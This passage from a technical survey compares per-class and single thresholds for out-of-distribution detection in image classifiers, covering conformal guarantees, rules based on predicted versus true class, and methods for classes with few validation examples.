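4. For a new input, compute the predicted class j and the score S(x). Accept the input if S(x) ≤ τⱼ and reject it otherwise.

If the network mistakes a cat in the validation set for a dog, that cat's score helps set the threshold for dogs. The detector also uses the predicted class at test time, because the new input's label is unknown.

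In the example with classes A and B, and with a classifier that never errs, an input with a score of 2.3 fails under the single threshold of 2.0. With per-class thresholds, it passes if the prediction is B and fails if it is A. An input with a score of 1.8 passes under the single threshold, but with per-class thresholds it fails if the prediction is A. Per-class thresholds therefore move false alarms from one class to another without lowering their overall rate.

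Per-class thresholds add little overhead, since the detector stores K numbers instead of one and looks up one for each input. If the score uses only logits, the detector needs no access to the network's internals. Guarrera and colleagues also mention a more ambitious option, a separate score function for each predicted class, and present the thresholds as a way to get a similar benefit with much less work. In the third step they use the plain 95% quantile. Taking the score at rank kⱼ instead gives the conformal guarantee.

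### Acceptance rates for seven classifiers

They tested the scheme on seven trained networks with 10 to 1,000 classes. Besides CIFAR-10 and the house numbers of SVHN, the datasets were GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs in 43 classes, CIFAR-100, which has small pictures in 100 classes, and ImageNet. WideResNet, DenseNet and AlexNet are the network designs. For each network, they set a single threshold and a set of per-class thresholds at 95% acceptance and measured the acceptance rate in each class. The results below are for the max-logit score, which is the largest logit with its sign reversed:

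| Classifier | Classes | Single threshold: lowest–highest class | Standard deviation | Per-class thresholds: lowest–highest class | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 WideResNet | 10 | 91.2–97.5% | 1.89 | 94.9–95.0% | 0.03 |
| CIFAR-10 DenseNet | 10 | 88.9–98.3% | 2.52 | 94.9–95.0% | 0.03 |
| SVHN WideResNet | 10 | 91.0–96.7% | 1.61 | 94.9–95.0% | 0.03 |
| GTSRB AlexNet | 43 | 75.9–100% | 5.52 | 93.3–95.0% | 0.39 |
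| CIFAR-100 WideResNet | 100 | 83.8–100% | 3.01 | 93.9–95.0% | 0.31 |
| CIFAR-100 DenseNet | 100 | 82.5–100% | 3.43 | 93.8–95.0% | 0.31 |
| ImageNet DenseNet | 1,000 | 72.9–100% | 4.82 | 90.0–94.9% | 0.63 |

With a single threshold, the false alarm rate on the CIFAR-10 WideResNet ranges from 2.5% to 8.8% across classes. On ImageNet, the rate reaches 27.1% in the worst class, more than five times the target.

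The energy score is a smooth approximation of the largest logit, so it gives almost the same spread as max-logit. Two detectors that learn from the logits of ID data did worse on the traffic signs. One scores an input by its distance to its nearest neighbours in the training data, and its lowest class acceptance rate was 32.5%. The other, a one-class support vector machine, learns a boundary around the ID data. It accepted only 0.8% of the inputs in its worst class while its overall rate stayed near 95%, as the averaging argument allows. Guarrera and colleagues had tuned both detectors for the best results on the test data, so good tuning does not prevent the problem.

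### Are the per-class rates too equal?

The figures for per-class thresholds are closer to 95% than chance permits on new images. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, or about 1,000 per class. Even a threshold with a true acceptance rate of exactly 95% would accept 950 of 1,000 new images only on average, with a standard deviation of 0.69 percentage points. If the threshold itself comes from 1,000 validation images, its true rate varies by about as much again, according to the Beta law. Together, the two sources of error give a standard deviation of about 1 point:

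√(2 × 0.95 × 0.05 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0097.

The reported value is 0.03 points. A larger validation set could not explain the gap, because the 0.69 points from the test images would remain. A class with a true rate of 95% has about a 12% chance of getting exactly 949 or 950 acceptances among 1,000 new images. The chance that all ten classes do so is less than one in a billion.

Rounding explains the reported values much better. Setting a threshold on n images and measuring the acceptance rate on the same images gives 95%, except for rounding to a whole number of images. With 1,013 images, 95% would be 962.35, so the threshold accepts 962, or 94.97%. Rounding down leaves a shortfall between 0 and 1/n, with a standard deviation of about 0.29/n. This is 0.03 percentage points for 1,000 images, 0.29 for 100 and 0.58 for 50. The reported values are 0.03 on CIFAR-10, 0.31 on CIFAR-100 with about 100 test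 images per class, and 0.63 on ImageNet with about 50.

Two other features of the results support the same conclusion. No class exceeds 95.0% under per-class thresholds, whereas about half should on new images. The per-class figures are also identical for every detector tested on a given network, although the single-threshold figures differ. Rounding would explain this because it depends only on the size of the group, whereas on new images each score would produce its own random deviations. The SVHN result fits less well, since rounding should give a spread of 0.01 points with about 2,600 test images per class, and the observed spread is 0.03. However, new images would give a spread of at least 0.4 points.

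Guarrera and colleagues therefore probably set the per-class thresholds on the same test images they used to measure the acceptance rates. This is an inference from the published numbers, although they describe a separate validation set as the usual practice and do not mention departing from it. If the inference is right, the near-perfect equality follows from the definition of a quantile and would appear with any score, even a random one.

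The expected variation does appear when the two sets are separate. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) sets alarm thresholds on half of the data and tests them on the other half, over 200 random splits. The average miss rate was at or just below the target in all 18 settings, but the detection rate had a standard deviation of about 1 point across splits.

### How much of the inequality is real?

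The same problem hardly affects the single-threshold results. A single threshold set on the test images would fix the overall rate at 95%, but it would leave the differences between classes. Some of the variation between classes is due to chance, because each class rate comes from a limited number of images. Chance matters little on CIFAR-10, where the lowest class rate, 91.2%, is more than five standard deviations below 95%.

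With many small classes, the highest and lowest observed acceptance rates are less informative. If every ImageNet class had a true acceptance rate of 95%, about 77 of the 1,000 classes would have an observed rate of 100% on 50 test images, and the lowest observed rate would probably be 82% or 84%. The reported minimum of 72.9% is too low to be due to chance alone, but that class's true rate is probably somewhat higher.

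A rough calculation separates chance from real differences by subtracting the variance due to the test images from the reported variance. The last column of the table gives the spread in true acceptance rates that the Beta law predicts for per-class thresholds, if an operator sets each one at rank kⱼ from as many validation images as the test set has per class. All values are standard deviations in percentage points:

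| Classifier | Images per class | Single threshold, reported | Due to chance in the test images | Single threshold, real differences | Per-class thresholds, expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 WideResNet | 1,000 | 1.9 | 0.7 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| CIFAR-100 WideResNet | 100 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| ImageNet DenseNet | 50 | 4.8 | 3.1 | 3.7 | 2.7 |

With 1,000 validation images per class, per-class thresholds cut the spread by more than half. With 100 per class on CIFAR-100, they would replace the real differences between classes with random errors of about the same size. A new validation set would at least change which classes have thresholds that are too low, whereas a single threshold always disadvantages the same high-scoring classes.

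## Should thresholds follow the true class or the predicted class?

Validation inputs have labels, but deployed inputs have only the class that the classifier predicts. Guarrera and colleagues group both by predicted class, although they justify separate thresholds by treating each true class as its own source of images. The two groupings coincide only where the classifier is right. An operator has three options:

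- Rule A: group the validation scores by predicted class, and give a new input the cutoff of its predicted class.
- Rule B: group the validation scores by true class, but give a new input the cutoff of its predicted class.
- Rule C: compute a separate score for each class, set the cutoff of class j from validation inputs whose true class is j, and accept a new input if it passes the cutoff of at least one class.

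The earlier two-class example shows how the results differ. Let the 800 inputs with a mean score of 0 be dogs and the 200 with a mean score of 1 be cats. Suppose that the classifier labels 40 of the cats as dogs and makes no other mistake, and that these 40 have the same spread of scores as the other cats. With a 5% target and a very large validation set, the false alarms are:

| | Dogs (800) | Cats (200) | Total |
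|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 33 | 17 | 50 |
| Rule B | 40 | 18 | 58 |
| Rule C, same score for both classes | 3 | 10 | 13 |

### Rule A: predicted class throughout

Training ends before validation begins, so the predicted class is a valid category for Mondrian conformal prediction. *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (2024) calls a grouping of this kind feature-dependent. The rank proof applies within each group, and if the operator uses the conformal rank there, then

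P(accept | Ŷ = j) ≥ 1 − α for every class j,

where Ŷ is the predicted class. This is a case of a general theorem in *Approximate Conditional Coverage & Calibration via Neural Model Approximations* (2022), which needs only exchangeability within each category.

The proof does not depend on the classifier's accuracy. It also does not use the true labels, so the validation inputs can be unlabelled, provided they are all ID.

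Rule A does not guarantee an acceptance rate for each true class. In the example, 8.6% of cats and 4.1% of dogs raise a false alarm, and the difference could be much larger. The classifier predicts "dog" for 840 inputs, and rule A rejects 42 of them. If the 40 mislabelled cats had the highest scores in that group, they would make up 40 of the 42 rejections. Together with 8 correctly labelled cats, 48 of the 200 cats (24%) would then raise a false alarm, even though rule A would still accept 95% of each predicted class. An operator who acts on the label may not mind, since rejecting a mislabelled cat stops it from being treated as a dog.

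Astronomers have used rule A to find rare objects. *Catching Disguised Transients with ASTRANet* (2026) describes a system that sorts the spectra of short-lived or variable objects, such as supernovae, into seven types and computes an anomaly score for each spectrum. The researchers set the cutoffs on 1,669 spectra and checked them on another 1,670. The target acceptance rate was 97.5%. The measured rate was 96.9% for the most common predicted type, which had 850 calibration spectra, but 78.7% for tidal disruption events (stars torn apart by a black hole), which had 42. The researchers attribute this shortfall to the small sample.

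Active galactic nuclei, another small group, had 18 calibration spectra, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/19, or 5.3%, and the stated formula cannot reject anything at α = 2.5%. In the reported results, however, the system rejected all 13 rare spectra that it had classified as active galactic nuclei. The per-class figures therefore probably come from a plain quantile without the "+1", which lacks the conformal guarantee.

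### Rule B: true class for calibration, predicted class in use

Rule B looks natural, because the cutoff for dogs then comes from dogs alone. But a cat that the classifier takes for a dog meets the dogs' cutoff of 1.645 instead of its own cutoff of 2.645. The chance that it scores above the lower cutoff is 26%, so the false alarm rate for cats rises to

0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 26% = 9.2%.

Haroush, Frostig and colleagues (2021), in *A Statistical Framework for Efficient Out of Distribution Detection*, put an upper limit on this damage. They treat detection as a statistical test of whether an input comes from the distribution of its predicted class. The detector computes a p-value from validation inputs whose true class is the predicted one, and rejects the input when the p-value is at most α. Their Proposition 2 states that

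P(false alarm) ≤ α · P(correct) + P(wrong),

where "correct" and "wrong" refer to the classifier's label. At α = 5% and an accuracy of 90%, the bound is 4.5% + 10% = 14.5%.

The proof splits false alarms into those with a correct label and those with a wrong one. For wrong labels it allows the worst case, in which the detector rejects every input. For correct labels it assumes that

P(reject | correct) ≤ α,

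and this step has a gap. Haroush and colleagues argue that the prediction depends only on the training data and the test image, so the p-value remains valid among correctly classified images. But the p-value depends on the same test image. The rank proof covers a cat drawn at random from all cats, whereas the cats that the classifier recognises may have a different distribution of scores.

A slightly weaker bound needs no such assumption. When the label is correct, a false alarm means that the input exceeds the cutoff of its own true class. At most a share α of all ID inputs do that, whatever their predicted label, so

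P(false alarm) ≤ P(the input exceeds its own class's cutoff) + P(wrong) ≤ α + P(wrong).

With the same numbers this gives 15%. The bound also holds within each true class, using that class's own error rate, and a class can reach it. Suppose the classifier labels 100 of 1,000 cats as dogs, all 100 score between the dogs' cutoff and the cats' cutoff, and the 50 cats above the cats' cutoff are all labeled correctly. The detector then rejects 150 cats, five more than the formula with the factor P(correct) allows.

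Such a case is unlikely with most scores, because misclassified inputs tend to look unusual too. In *Catching Disguised Transients with ASTRANet*, the anomaly score separated misclassified from correctly classified spectra with an AUROC of 0.83, measured on 3,396 test spectra of known types, 456 of which were misclassified. The assumption and the 14.5% bound both hold if correctly classified inputs exceed their own class's cutoff no more often than misclassified inputs do.

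The difference of half a percentage point between the two bounds matters less than P(wrong), which no choice of α removes. Haroush and colleagues suggest adjusting the p-values for it, but with 90% accuracy, neither bound guarantees a false alarm rate of 5%, even at α = 0. With 98% accuracy, setting α to 3% is enough to guarantee that rate.

Both bounds describe the worst case, and the actual rate can be far lower. It can fall below α, although Haroush and colleagues state that it is at least α. If the classifier mistook some dogs for cats instead, those dogs would face a looser cutoff than their own and raise fewer false alarms.

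Haroush and colleagues use the predicted class in their own experiments. Their detector, MaSF, takes the largest activation in each channel of the network, turns it into a p-value for the predicted class, and combines the p-values first within each layer and then across layers. Over 18 combinations of network, ID dataset and OOD dataset, it caught an average of 96.4% of outliers at a false alarm rate of 5%, compared with 46.7% for the softmax baseline. To compare methods fairly, they set the final cutoff on the ID test images so that the overall false alarm rate was 5%. The benchmark therefore measures how well the score separates ID from OOD images but does not test Proposition 2.

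### Rule C: passing one cutoff is enough

For each class j, Rule C needs a score sⱼ(x) that measures how unlike class j the input looks, such as the Mahalanobis distance dⱼ(x) to the mean of class j or the negative of the class j logit. The operator computes sⱼ for the validation inputs whose true class is j and sets τⱼ to the score at the conformal rank. The detector accepts a new input if sⱼ(x) ≤ τⱼ for at least one j.

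For an ID input whose true class is y, the score s_y(x) is exchangeable with the validation scores of class y, so it is at or below τ_y with probability at least 1 − α. Whenever that happens, the detector accepts the input, whatever the other scores are. Hence

P(accept | true class y) ≥ 1 − α for every class y.

The classifier's mistakes do not weaken this guarantee, because the detector does not need the true class. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe the same idea as trying each possible label for the test input.

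The detector computes a p-value for each class j by comparing sⱼ(x) with that class's validation scores, and rejects the input only if the largest p-value is at most α. Proposition 1 of Haroush and colleagues covers this rule, and its proof uses the fact that the largest p-value cannot be smaller than that of the true class. The individual tests don't need a stricter level than α, because a false alarm requires all of them to reject, including the one for the true class. Running many tests usually requires a stricter level for each because any one of them could raise a false alarm.

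The guarantee covers only acceptance, so an accepted input can still have the wrong label. If the classifier labels a cat as a dog, the image may pass only the cat cutoff, and the detector then accepts it with the label "dog". To avoid this, the system can report every class whose cutoff the input passes instead of a single label.

Rule C also depends on correct labels in the validation data. If 2% of the images labelled "dog" show something else and score far above real dogs, they account for two of the five percentage points allowed for false alarms. The cutoff then rejects only about 3% of real dogs, and more outliers pass.

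Rule C does not work well with a score that ignores the class, such as the energy. If sⱼ(x) is the same number S(x) for every j, then passing at least one cutoff means passing the highest, and the rule becomes

accept if S(x) ≤ max(τ₁, τ₂, …, τ_K).

This is again a single threshold, the loosest of all. In the cats and dogs example, it is the cats' cutoff of 2.645, which accepts 99.6% of dogs. If outliers labelled as dogs have the scores used earlier, with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, rule A would miss 26% of them and rule C would miss 43%.

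Chance makes the collapse worse when there are many classes. Suppose that 1,000 classes have identical score distributions and 50 validation inputs each, and that we set each cutoff for a 95% acceptance rate. Random variation alone would typically push the highest of the 1,000 acceptance rates to about 99.9%.

### Prediction sets that may be empty

The classes whose cutoffs an input passes form a prediction set, and rule C rejects the input when this set is empty. *Class conditional conformal prediction for multiple inputs by p-value aggregation* (2025) describes such a set as the result of running one test per class. An empty set and a set with several labels both leave the class undecided, but for different reasons. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) explains that, with two classes, an empty set means neither label fits well enough and a set of two means both fit.

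Statisticians first studied these sets to handle ambiguous inputs. In *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels*, Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman (2016) look for the sets that are smallest on average while containing the true label with a chosen probability in every class. They prove that the best such set includes class j when its probability given the input, p(j | x), is at least a cutoff tⱼ for that class. The set can be empty when classes are well separated, when the allowed error is large, or when an input fits no known class.

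Sadinle and colleagues treat empty sets as a defect and offer two remedies. One gives each empty set the label predicted by an ordinary classifier. The other lowers the cutoffs step by step until no input has an empty set, while adding as few extra labels as possible. Either remedy would prevent an OOD detector based on rule C from rejecting any input.

Class probabilities are a poor basis for rejection. An input is rejected when its prediction set is empty, meaning every p(j | x) is below its cutoff tⱼ. Because the probabilities sum to one, this can't happen if the cutoffs sum to one or less, however strange the input. Sadinle and colleagues give an example with three overlapping classes. Some inputs have an empty set at an error level of 20% per class, fewer do at 10%, and none do at 5%.

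Hechtlinger, Póczos and Wasserman (2018), in *Cautious Deep Learning*, turn the empty set into a feature that means "I don't know". They explain the weakness of p(j | x) by its formula,

p(j | x) = p(x | j) p(j) / p(x).

Computing p(j | x) involves dividing by p(x), which removes the information about how rare the input is, so an input far from all training data can still have a probability near one for some class. Empty sets are also most likely when all classes are equally probable, though such inputs should get a large set. Hechtlinger and colleagues therefore use p(x | j), the density of class j at the input, which is low for every class when the input resembles none of them.

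The astronomical spectra show the same weakness in practice. The researchers built sets from softmax probabilities, with one cutoff for all types. At α = 10%, 77.5% of the rare spectra had a set with exactly one label, which was necessarily wrong. Even at α = 20%, only 40% of them had an empty set.

Densities also ignore what distinguishes one class from another. Guan and Tibshirani (2019), in *Prediction and outlier detection in classification problems*, address this with BCOPS (balanced and conformal optimized prediction sets). For each class, they train a model to tell that class's training examples from the unlabelled data to be classified, which may contain outliers. An input that looks much more like the unlabelled data than like any known class gets an empty prediction set. To keep the ranks valid, they split the training and unlabelled data in half and score each half with the model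 trained on the other.

In a simulation with ten features, the first feature separated two known classes and the outliers differed from both in the second. All three methods set their cutoffs for 95% acceptance by the true class:

| Score | Outliers with an empty set | Known inputs with only the true label |
|---|---|---|
| Class density | 46% | 57% |
| Class probability | 20% | 94% |
| BCOPS | 84% | 95% |

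The true class was in the set for 94% to 97% of known inputs in every case, so you can't tell from the guarantee which score finds outliers. Guan and Tibshirani also trained on the handwritten digits 0 to 5 and tested on all ten. BCOPS was best on the unseen digits, though slightly worse than class probabilities on the known ones. Its advantage depends on a batch of deployment data that already contains the outliers, which an operator doesn't have on the first day.

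### New labels from the same population

In some applications, new classes are part of normal operation. A face recognition system, for example, regularly receives images of new people, who come from the same population as those already in its data. *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studies this case. It differs from OOD detection because all the data, including those with new labels, are exchangeable.

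An ordinary prediction set can contain only labels already observed, so it misses the true label whenever that label is new. Xie and colleagues prove that the probability of containing the true label can fall below 1 − α by as much as the probability of a new label. In one of their models, with 100 observations, the next label is new half of the time, so an ordinary method with a 90% target contains the true label at most 50% of the time.

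One method adds a "joker" to the prediction set, a symbol that stands for every label not yet seen. A separate test, which uses part of the error budget α, determines when to include it. The test builds on the Good–Turing estimator, which estimates the probability of a new species from the number of species observed only once. With the joker, the set contains the right answer with probability at least 1 − α, even when that answer is a new label.

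Rule C cannot guarantee this for outliers, because the validation data don't show how often they occur or what they look like. The method of Xie and colleagues would not cover them either, since a house number sent to an animal classifier is not from the population that supplied the labels. Xie and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, so that a system could recognise new labels and abstain on genuine outliers.

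### The price of many classes

Under rule C, an outlier is missed if it passes any of the K cutoffs. Let aⱼ be the share of outliers that pass class j's cutoff. The share of outliers missed is at least the largest aⱼ and at most the sum a₁ + a₂ + … + a_K. If each class accepts 0.1% of outliers, independently of the others, 10 classes miss 1% and 1,000 classes miss 63%. In practice, similar classes tend to accept the same outliers, so the rate grows more slowly with K.

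With the same scores and cutoffs, rule C accepts everything that rule B accepts, because passing the predicted class's cutoff is enough under either rule. Rule C also accepts inputs that fail this cutoff but pass another class's. Some of these are ID inputs that rule B would wrongly reject, whether or not the classifier labels them correctly, and the rest are outliers. If the predicted class is the one with the lowest score and all cutoffs are equal, the two rules accept the same inputs. The number of extra outliers that rule C accepts therefore depends on how much the cutoffs differ as well as on the number of classes.

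In an experiment by Hechtlinger and colleagues on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, at a setting where the prediction set contained the true label for half of the images, it held 2.7 labels on average and was empty for 25% of images. Thus half of the images that failed the cutoff of their true class passed the cutoff of some other class. This lowers the false alarm rate, but an outlier can also be accepted by passing the cutoff of any class.

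One remedy is to make the region of inputs that each class accepts as small as possible. In *Learning Acceptance Regions for Many Classes with Anomaly Detection*, Wang and Qiao (2022) shrink each region separately, while limiting how many members of its own class it rejects, and train all classes in parallel. They can do this because the average size of the prediction set equals the sum, over all classes, of the share of deployment data that each region accepts. Like BCOPS, their method needs unlabelled deployment data.

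Another remedy is to check only the predicted class. In *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026) test whether there is enough evidence for that class to accept the input. They combine a class-specific measure with a global one and choose the weights using only known data. On datasets of birds, aircraft and difficult ImageNet images, this method accepted substantially fewer unknown objects with high confidence while rejecting known inputs at the same rate.

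### Choosing between the rules

Rule A suits an operator who acts on the predicted label and wants to limit the false alarms under each label. Rule C is the only one that protects every true class, and its guarantee still holds if class frequencies change, while rule A's may not. There is little reason to use rule B, because rule A gives nearly the same cutoffs without needing labels when the classifier is almost always right, and rule B guarantees very little when the classifier is often wrong.

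| | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation scores grouped by | Predicted class | True class | True class |
| Cutoff for a new input | That of the predicted class | That of the predicted class | Any class's cutoff will do |
| Score | Any | Any | A separate one for each class |
| Labels on validation inputs | Not needed | Needed | Needed |
| Guarantee for ID inputs at α = 5% | At least 95% accepted in each predicted class | False alarm rate at most 5% plus the classifier's error rate | At least 95% accepted in each true class |
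| Main weakness | A class that the classifier often mislabels can fall far below 95% | Cannot guarantee a target below the classifier's error rate | Accepts every outlier that rule B accepts with the same scores, and often more |

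## What can be done for classes with few validation examples?

The rules in the previous section all take a quantile of the validation scores within each class, but some classes have too few scores for this. With a 95% target, a class with fewer than 19 examples gets an infinite cutoff. Guarrera and colleagues list scarce classes as a limitation of their scheme and leave the problem to future work.

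An infinite cutoff does more harm under rule C than under rule A. Under rule A, the detector accepts every input that the classifier assigns to the class with that cutoff, including outliers. Under rule C, an input has to pass only one class's cutoff, so one infinite cutoff makes the detector accept every input.

An operator can lower the target true positive rate for a small class. A threshold set at the largest of n validation scores accepts a new input from that class with probability n/(n + 1), so 12 examples support a target of 92.3% and 9 support 90%. These are averages over validation sets, and the rate for one validation set can be much lower. Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes*, calculate that with 10 examples and a 90% target, a class has an 11% chance of a true positive rate below 80%.

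More data may be easy to collect under rule A, which needs no labels, but it takes about 19,000 familiar inputs to get 19 examples of a class that receives 0.1% of the predictions.

### Guarantees for all classes at once

For a single class, 95% acceptance with 95% confidence takes 59 examples. If there are K classes and all of them must reach 95% acceptance at the same time, each class can have only a small chance of failing. The union bound states that the chance of at least one failure is at most the sum of the separate chances, so it is enough to allow each class a chance of 0.05/K. Even with every cutoff at the largest validation score, this requires 0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05/K:

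| Classes | Examples needed in each class |
|---|---|
| 1 | 59 |
| 10 | 104 |
| 100 | 149 |
| 1,000 | 194 |

The number of validation examples needed per class grows slowly, with the logarithm of K. If the scores in different classes are independent, the union bound is close to exact, since the exact calculation lowers each of the last three figures by only one. Still, 1,000 classes need 194 validation images each, or 194,000 in total, and ImageNet's validation set has 50 per class.

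A cutoff at the largest of 149 scores accepts 99.3% of the class on average. In the earlier example with normally distributed scores, a detector with that acceptance rate misses 40% of outliers instead of 25%. More data allow a lower cutoff, so the detector misses fewer outliers. With 100 classes and 1,000 examples in each, the cutoff can be the 972nd smallest score, which accepts 97.1% on average.

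Without such a margin, some classes will do badly by chance alone. Suppose that 100 classes have 100 validation examples each, that all assumptions hold, and that the operator uses the ordinary rank of 96. By the Beta law, each acceptance rate is then an independent draw from Beta(96, 5), which has a mean of 95.0%. The lowest of the 100 rates has a median of 88.3%, and nine times out of ten it lies between 85.2% and 90.3%. The worst class therefore typically has more than twice the intended false alarm rate, although nothing has gone wrong. Other sample sizes give these values:

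| Examples in each of 100 classes | Average acceptance | Median of the lowest class | Chance that some class is below 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 95.0% | 77% | over 99% |
| 50 | 96.1% | 87% | 97% |
| 100 | 95.0% | 88% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 95.0% | 93% | under 0.01% |

Rare classes often lack validation data because training has used most of their examples. Xie and colleagues split the labelled data between training and validation according to how common each label is, rather than at random, and reweight the scores to keep the overall guarantee. Full conformal prediction needs no split, but it requires repeated refitting. In *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers*, Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu (2026) estimate that this would take about 500 seconds per ImageNet image with ordinary training. They reduce the time to about 0.03 seconds by first ruling out unlikely labels and then updating only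 a simple classifier on fixed image features. Because this update is approximate, the formal guarantee no longer strictly applies, and even the exact method guarantees only the overall rate, not the rate for each class.

### Sharing the single threshold

The simplest remedy is to use the single threshold for every class with few validation examples. This threshold is finite and stable because it uses all the validation data, but it doesn't guarantee the target true positive rate for each of those classes.

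Most research on better remedies concerns prediction sets like those of rule C and focuses on each class's coverage, the share of its inputs that pass the class's own cutoff. Ding and colleagues found that, at a 90% target on ImageNet, a single threshold for all classes covered 99.2% of flamingos but only 50.8% of water jugs.

Rare classes make it harder to choose between a single threshold and per-class thresholds. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (Ding, Fermanian and Salmon, 2025) uses Pl@ntNet-300K, which contains photographs of 1,081 plant species, many with only a few images. With a single threshold and a target coverage of 90%, 421 species had a measured coverage of 50% or less. With per-class thresholds none did, but the average prediction set grew from 1.57 species to 780, because a species with an infinite threshold is in every set. Chance inflates the figure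 of 421, because most species have fewer than 10 test images. A species with two test images and a true coverage of 90%, for example, has a 19% chance of a measured coverage of 50% or less.

Ding, Fermanian and Salmon propose a compromise that mixes the two cutoffs:

new cutoff = w · τⱼ + (1 − w) · τ,

where τⱼ is the class's own cutoff, τ is the single threshold and w is a weight between 0 and 1. Their score is one minus the class probability, so they replace an infinite τⱼ by 1, the highest possible score. Lowering w from 1 to 0.99 cut the average set on the plant data from 780 species to 7.6. The mixed cutoff lies between the other two, so an input that passes both of them also passes the mixture. Each of the two fails with probability at most α, which gives an overall coverage of at least 1 − 2α. In their experiments it stayed close to 1 − α.

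They also tried changing the score. Dividing the probability of class j by its frequency p(j) and applying one threshold t to the result means including the class when

p(j | x) ≥ t · p(j).

Rare classes thus get a more lenient cutoff without any validation examples of their own. This reduced the 421 species to 180, with an average of 2.57 species per set, and kept the overall guarantee of 1 − α.

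### Grouping classes with similar scores

Ding and colleagues' clustered conformal prediction pools classes whose scores have similar distributions. They first use one part of the validation data to group the classes, describing each class by several quantiles of its scores and applying k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. They then use the other part to compute one conformal cutoff per group. Classes with too few examples to cluster go into a "null" group, which gets the single threshold.

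Pooling validation examples across classes reduces the effect of chance on the acceptance rate. At a 95% target, the acceptance rate for one class with 20 examples has a standard deviation of 4.5 points. Pooling ten such classes with identical score distributions gives 200 examples and reduces the standard deviation to 1.5 points.

In exchange, the guarantee covers only the group as a whole. If the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the score distributions of any two classes in the group is at most ε, each class still has a coverage of at least 1 − α − ε. This distance is the largest gap between the shares of the two classes that score below any given value. Suppose two equally common classes have normal scores with standard deviation 1 and means of 0 and 0.2. Then ε is 8 points and the bound for a 95% target is 87%, but the class with the higher scores reaches 94%. The bound is loose because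 it uses the largest gap at any score, while only the gap at the cutoff affects coverage.

The following ImageNet results are for a 90% target. The gap is the average distance between a class's coverage and 90%, in percentage points, and it counts coverage that is too high as well as too low:

| Validation examples per class | Gap, single threshold | Gap, per-class | Gap, clustered | Set size, per-class | Set size, clustered |
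|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.2 | 7.7 | 4.9 | 354 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 3.9 | 23.0 | 2.7 |
| 50 | 5.3 | 3.4 | 3.1 | 5.1 | 2.6 |
| 75 | 5.2 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 2.7 |

With 10 examples per class, separate thresholds gave less even results across classes than a single threshold. Ding and colleagues recommend a single threshold when most classes have fewer than about 10 examples, thresholds shared within clusters of classes when most have around 20 to 75, and per-class thresholds once the rarest class has about 100. These figures come from experiments at α = 10%. At α = 5%, the same relative precision requires about twice as many examples.

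### Borrowing by similarity

Grouping ignores any similarity between classes in different groups, so Ding, Fermanian and Salmon also tested a kernel-weighted method. It sets the cutoff for class j at a weighted quantile of the scores from all classes, with more weight on scores from classes that resemble class j. A bandwidth setting controls how quickly the weight falls as classes become less alike. The resulting cutoffs range from the per-class ones, when the bandwidth is very narrow, to the single threshold, when it is very wide.

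The method needs a measure of similarity between classes that works even for those with almost no validation scores. The main experiments use the number of training examples, because a classifier tends to give low probabilities to classes it has rarely seen. Weighting breaks the ordinary guarantee, but adjusting the level on 5,000 held-out examples restores an overall coverage of 1 − α. The method did no better than mixing the two cutoffs, so its main advantage is the stronger overall guarantee.

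### Predicting a cutoff from the classifier's weights

Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026), in *Predicted Class Correction*, deal with classes that have no validation examples at all. Their method, PCC, uses the last layer of the network, which has one row of weights per class. If a row lies close to many others, the classifier easily confuses that class, and its inputs tend to need a looser cutoff. PCC learns this relation from classes that have data and applies it to the rest:

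1. For each class with at least 25 validation examples, compute the offset τⱼ − τ between its own cutoff and the single threshold.
2. Fit a ridge regression, a linear regression that penalises large coefficients, to predict the offset from nine descriptors. Eight describe the class's row of weights, such as its length and its distance from neighbouring rows, and the ninth is the class's frequency.
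3. Multiply every predicted offset by a factor λ between 0 and 1. Choose the λ that gives the highest worst-class coverage among the classes with data.
4. On separate validation data, subtract the shrunken offset of each input's class from its score, and take the conformal quantile of the results.

The cutoff for class j is then

τ + λ · g(j) + c,

where g(j) is the predicted offset and the constant c makes τ + c equal to the quantile from step 4.

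The shrinkage matters a great deal because one badly predicted offset can lower worst-class coverage, even if many others are good. On ImageNet, the procedure chose λ = 0.1 every time, and using the offsets at full strength lowered worst-class coverage by 58 points.

Only the last step has a coverage guarantee. The offsets are fixed before it, so subtracting them defines a new score to which the rank proof applies. Overall coverage is therefore at least 1 − α for the mix of classes in the validation data, but there is no guarantee for any individual class. In the experiments, that mix excludes the classes without data, because the researchers had deleted their validation examples.

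To test PCC, Octadion and colleagues removed all validation examples of 300 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and set a 90% coverage target. They adjusted every method to the same average set size, since larger sets would raise coverage. Over five random splits, PCC raised the lowest coverage among the 300 classes by 5.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 11.0). An oracle that computed the offsets from the test labels raised it by 14.0 points. In one split, the class with the lowest coverage under the single threshold was a piece of audio equipment. PCC raised that class's cutoff from 0.9657 to 0.9812 and its coverage from 65.8% to 75.0%.

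None of the eight published methods in the comparison had a gain distinguishable from zero. A simpler method, which groups the classes by the same nine descriptors and gives each group one cutoff, gained 5.4 points. This came close to the regression's gain, and the experiment did not establish which method was better. The gain may therefore come from the descriptors rather than the regression.

The improvement lowers coverage for some other classes. In the first split, 11% of the 300 classes gained coverage and 43% lost some, and average coverage fell from 90.4% to 90.0%. The gain is also less certain at stricter targets. It was 4.0 points for 95% coverage, with an interval from −0.8 to 8.8, and zero for 99%.

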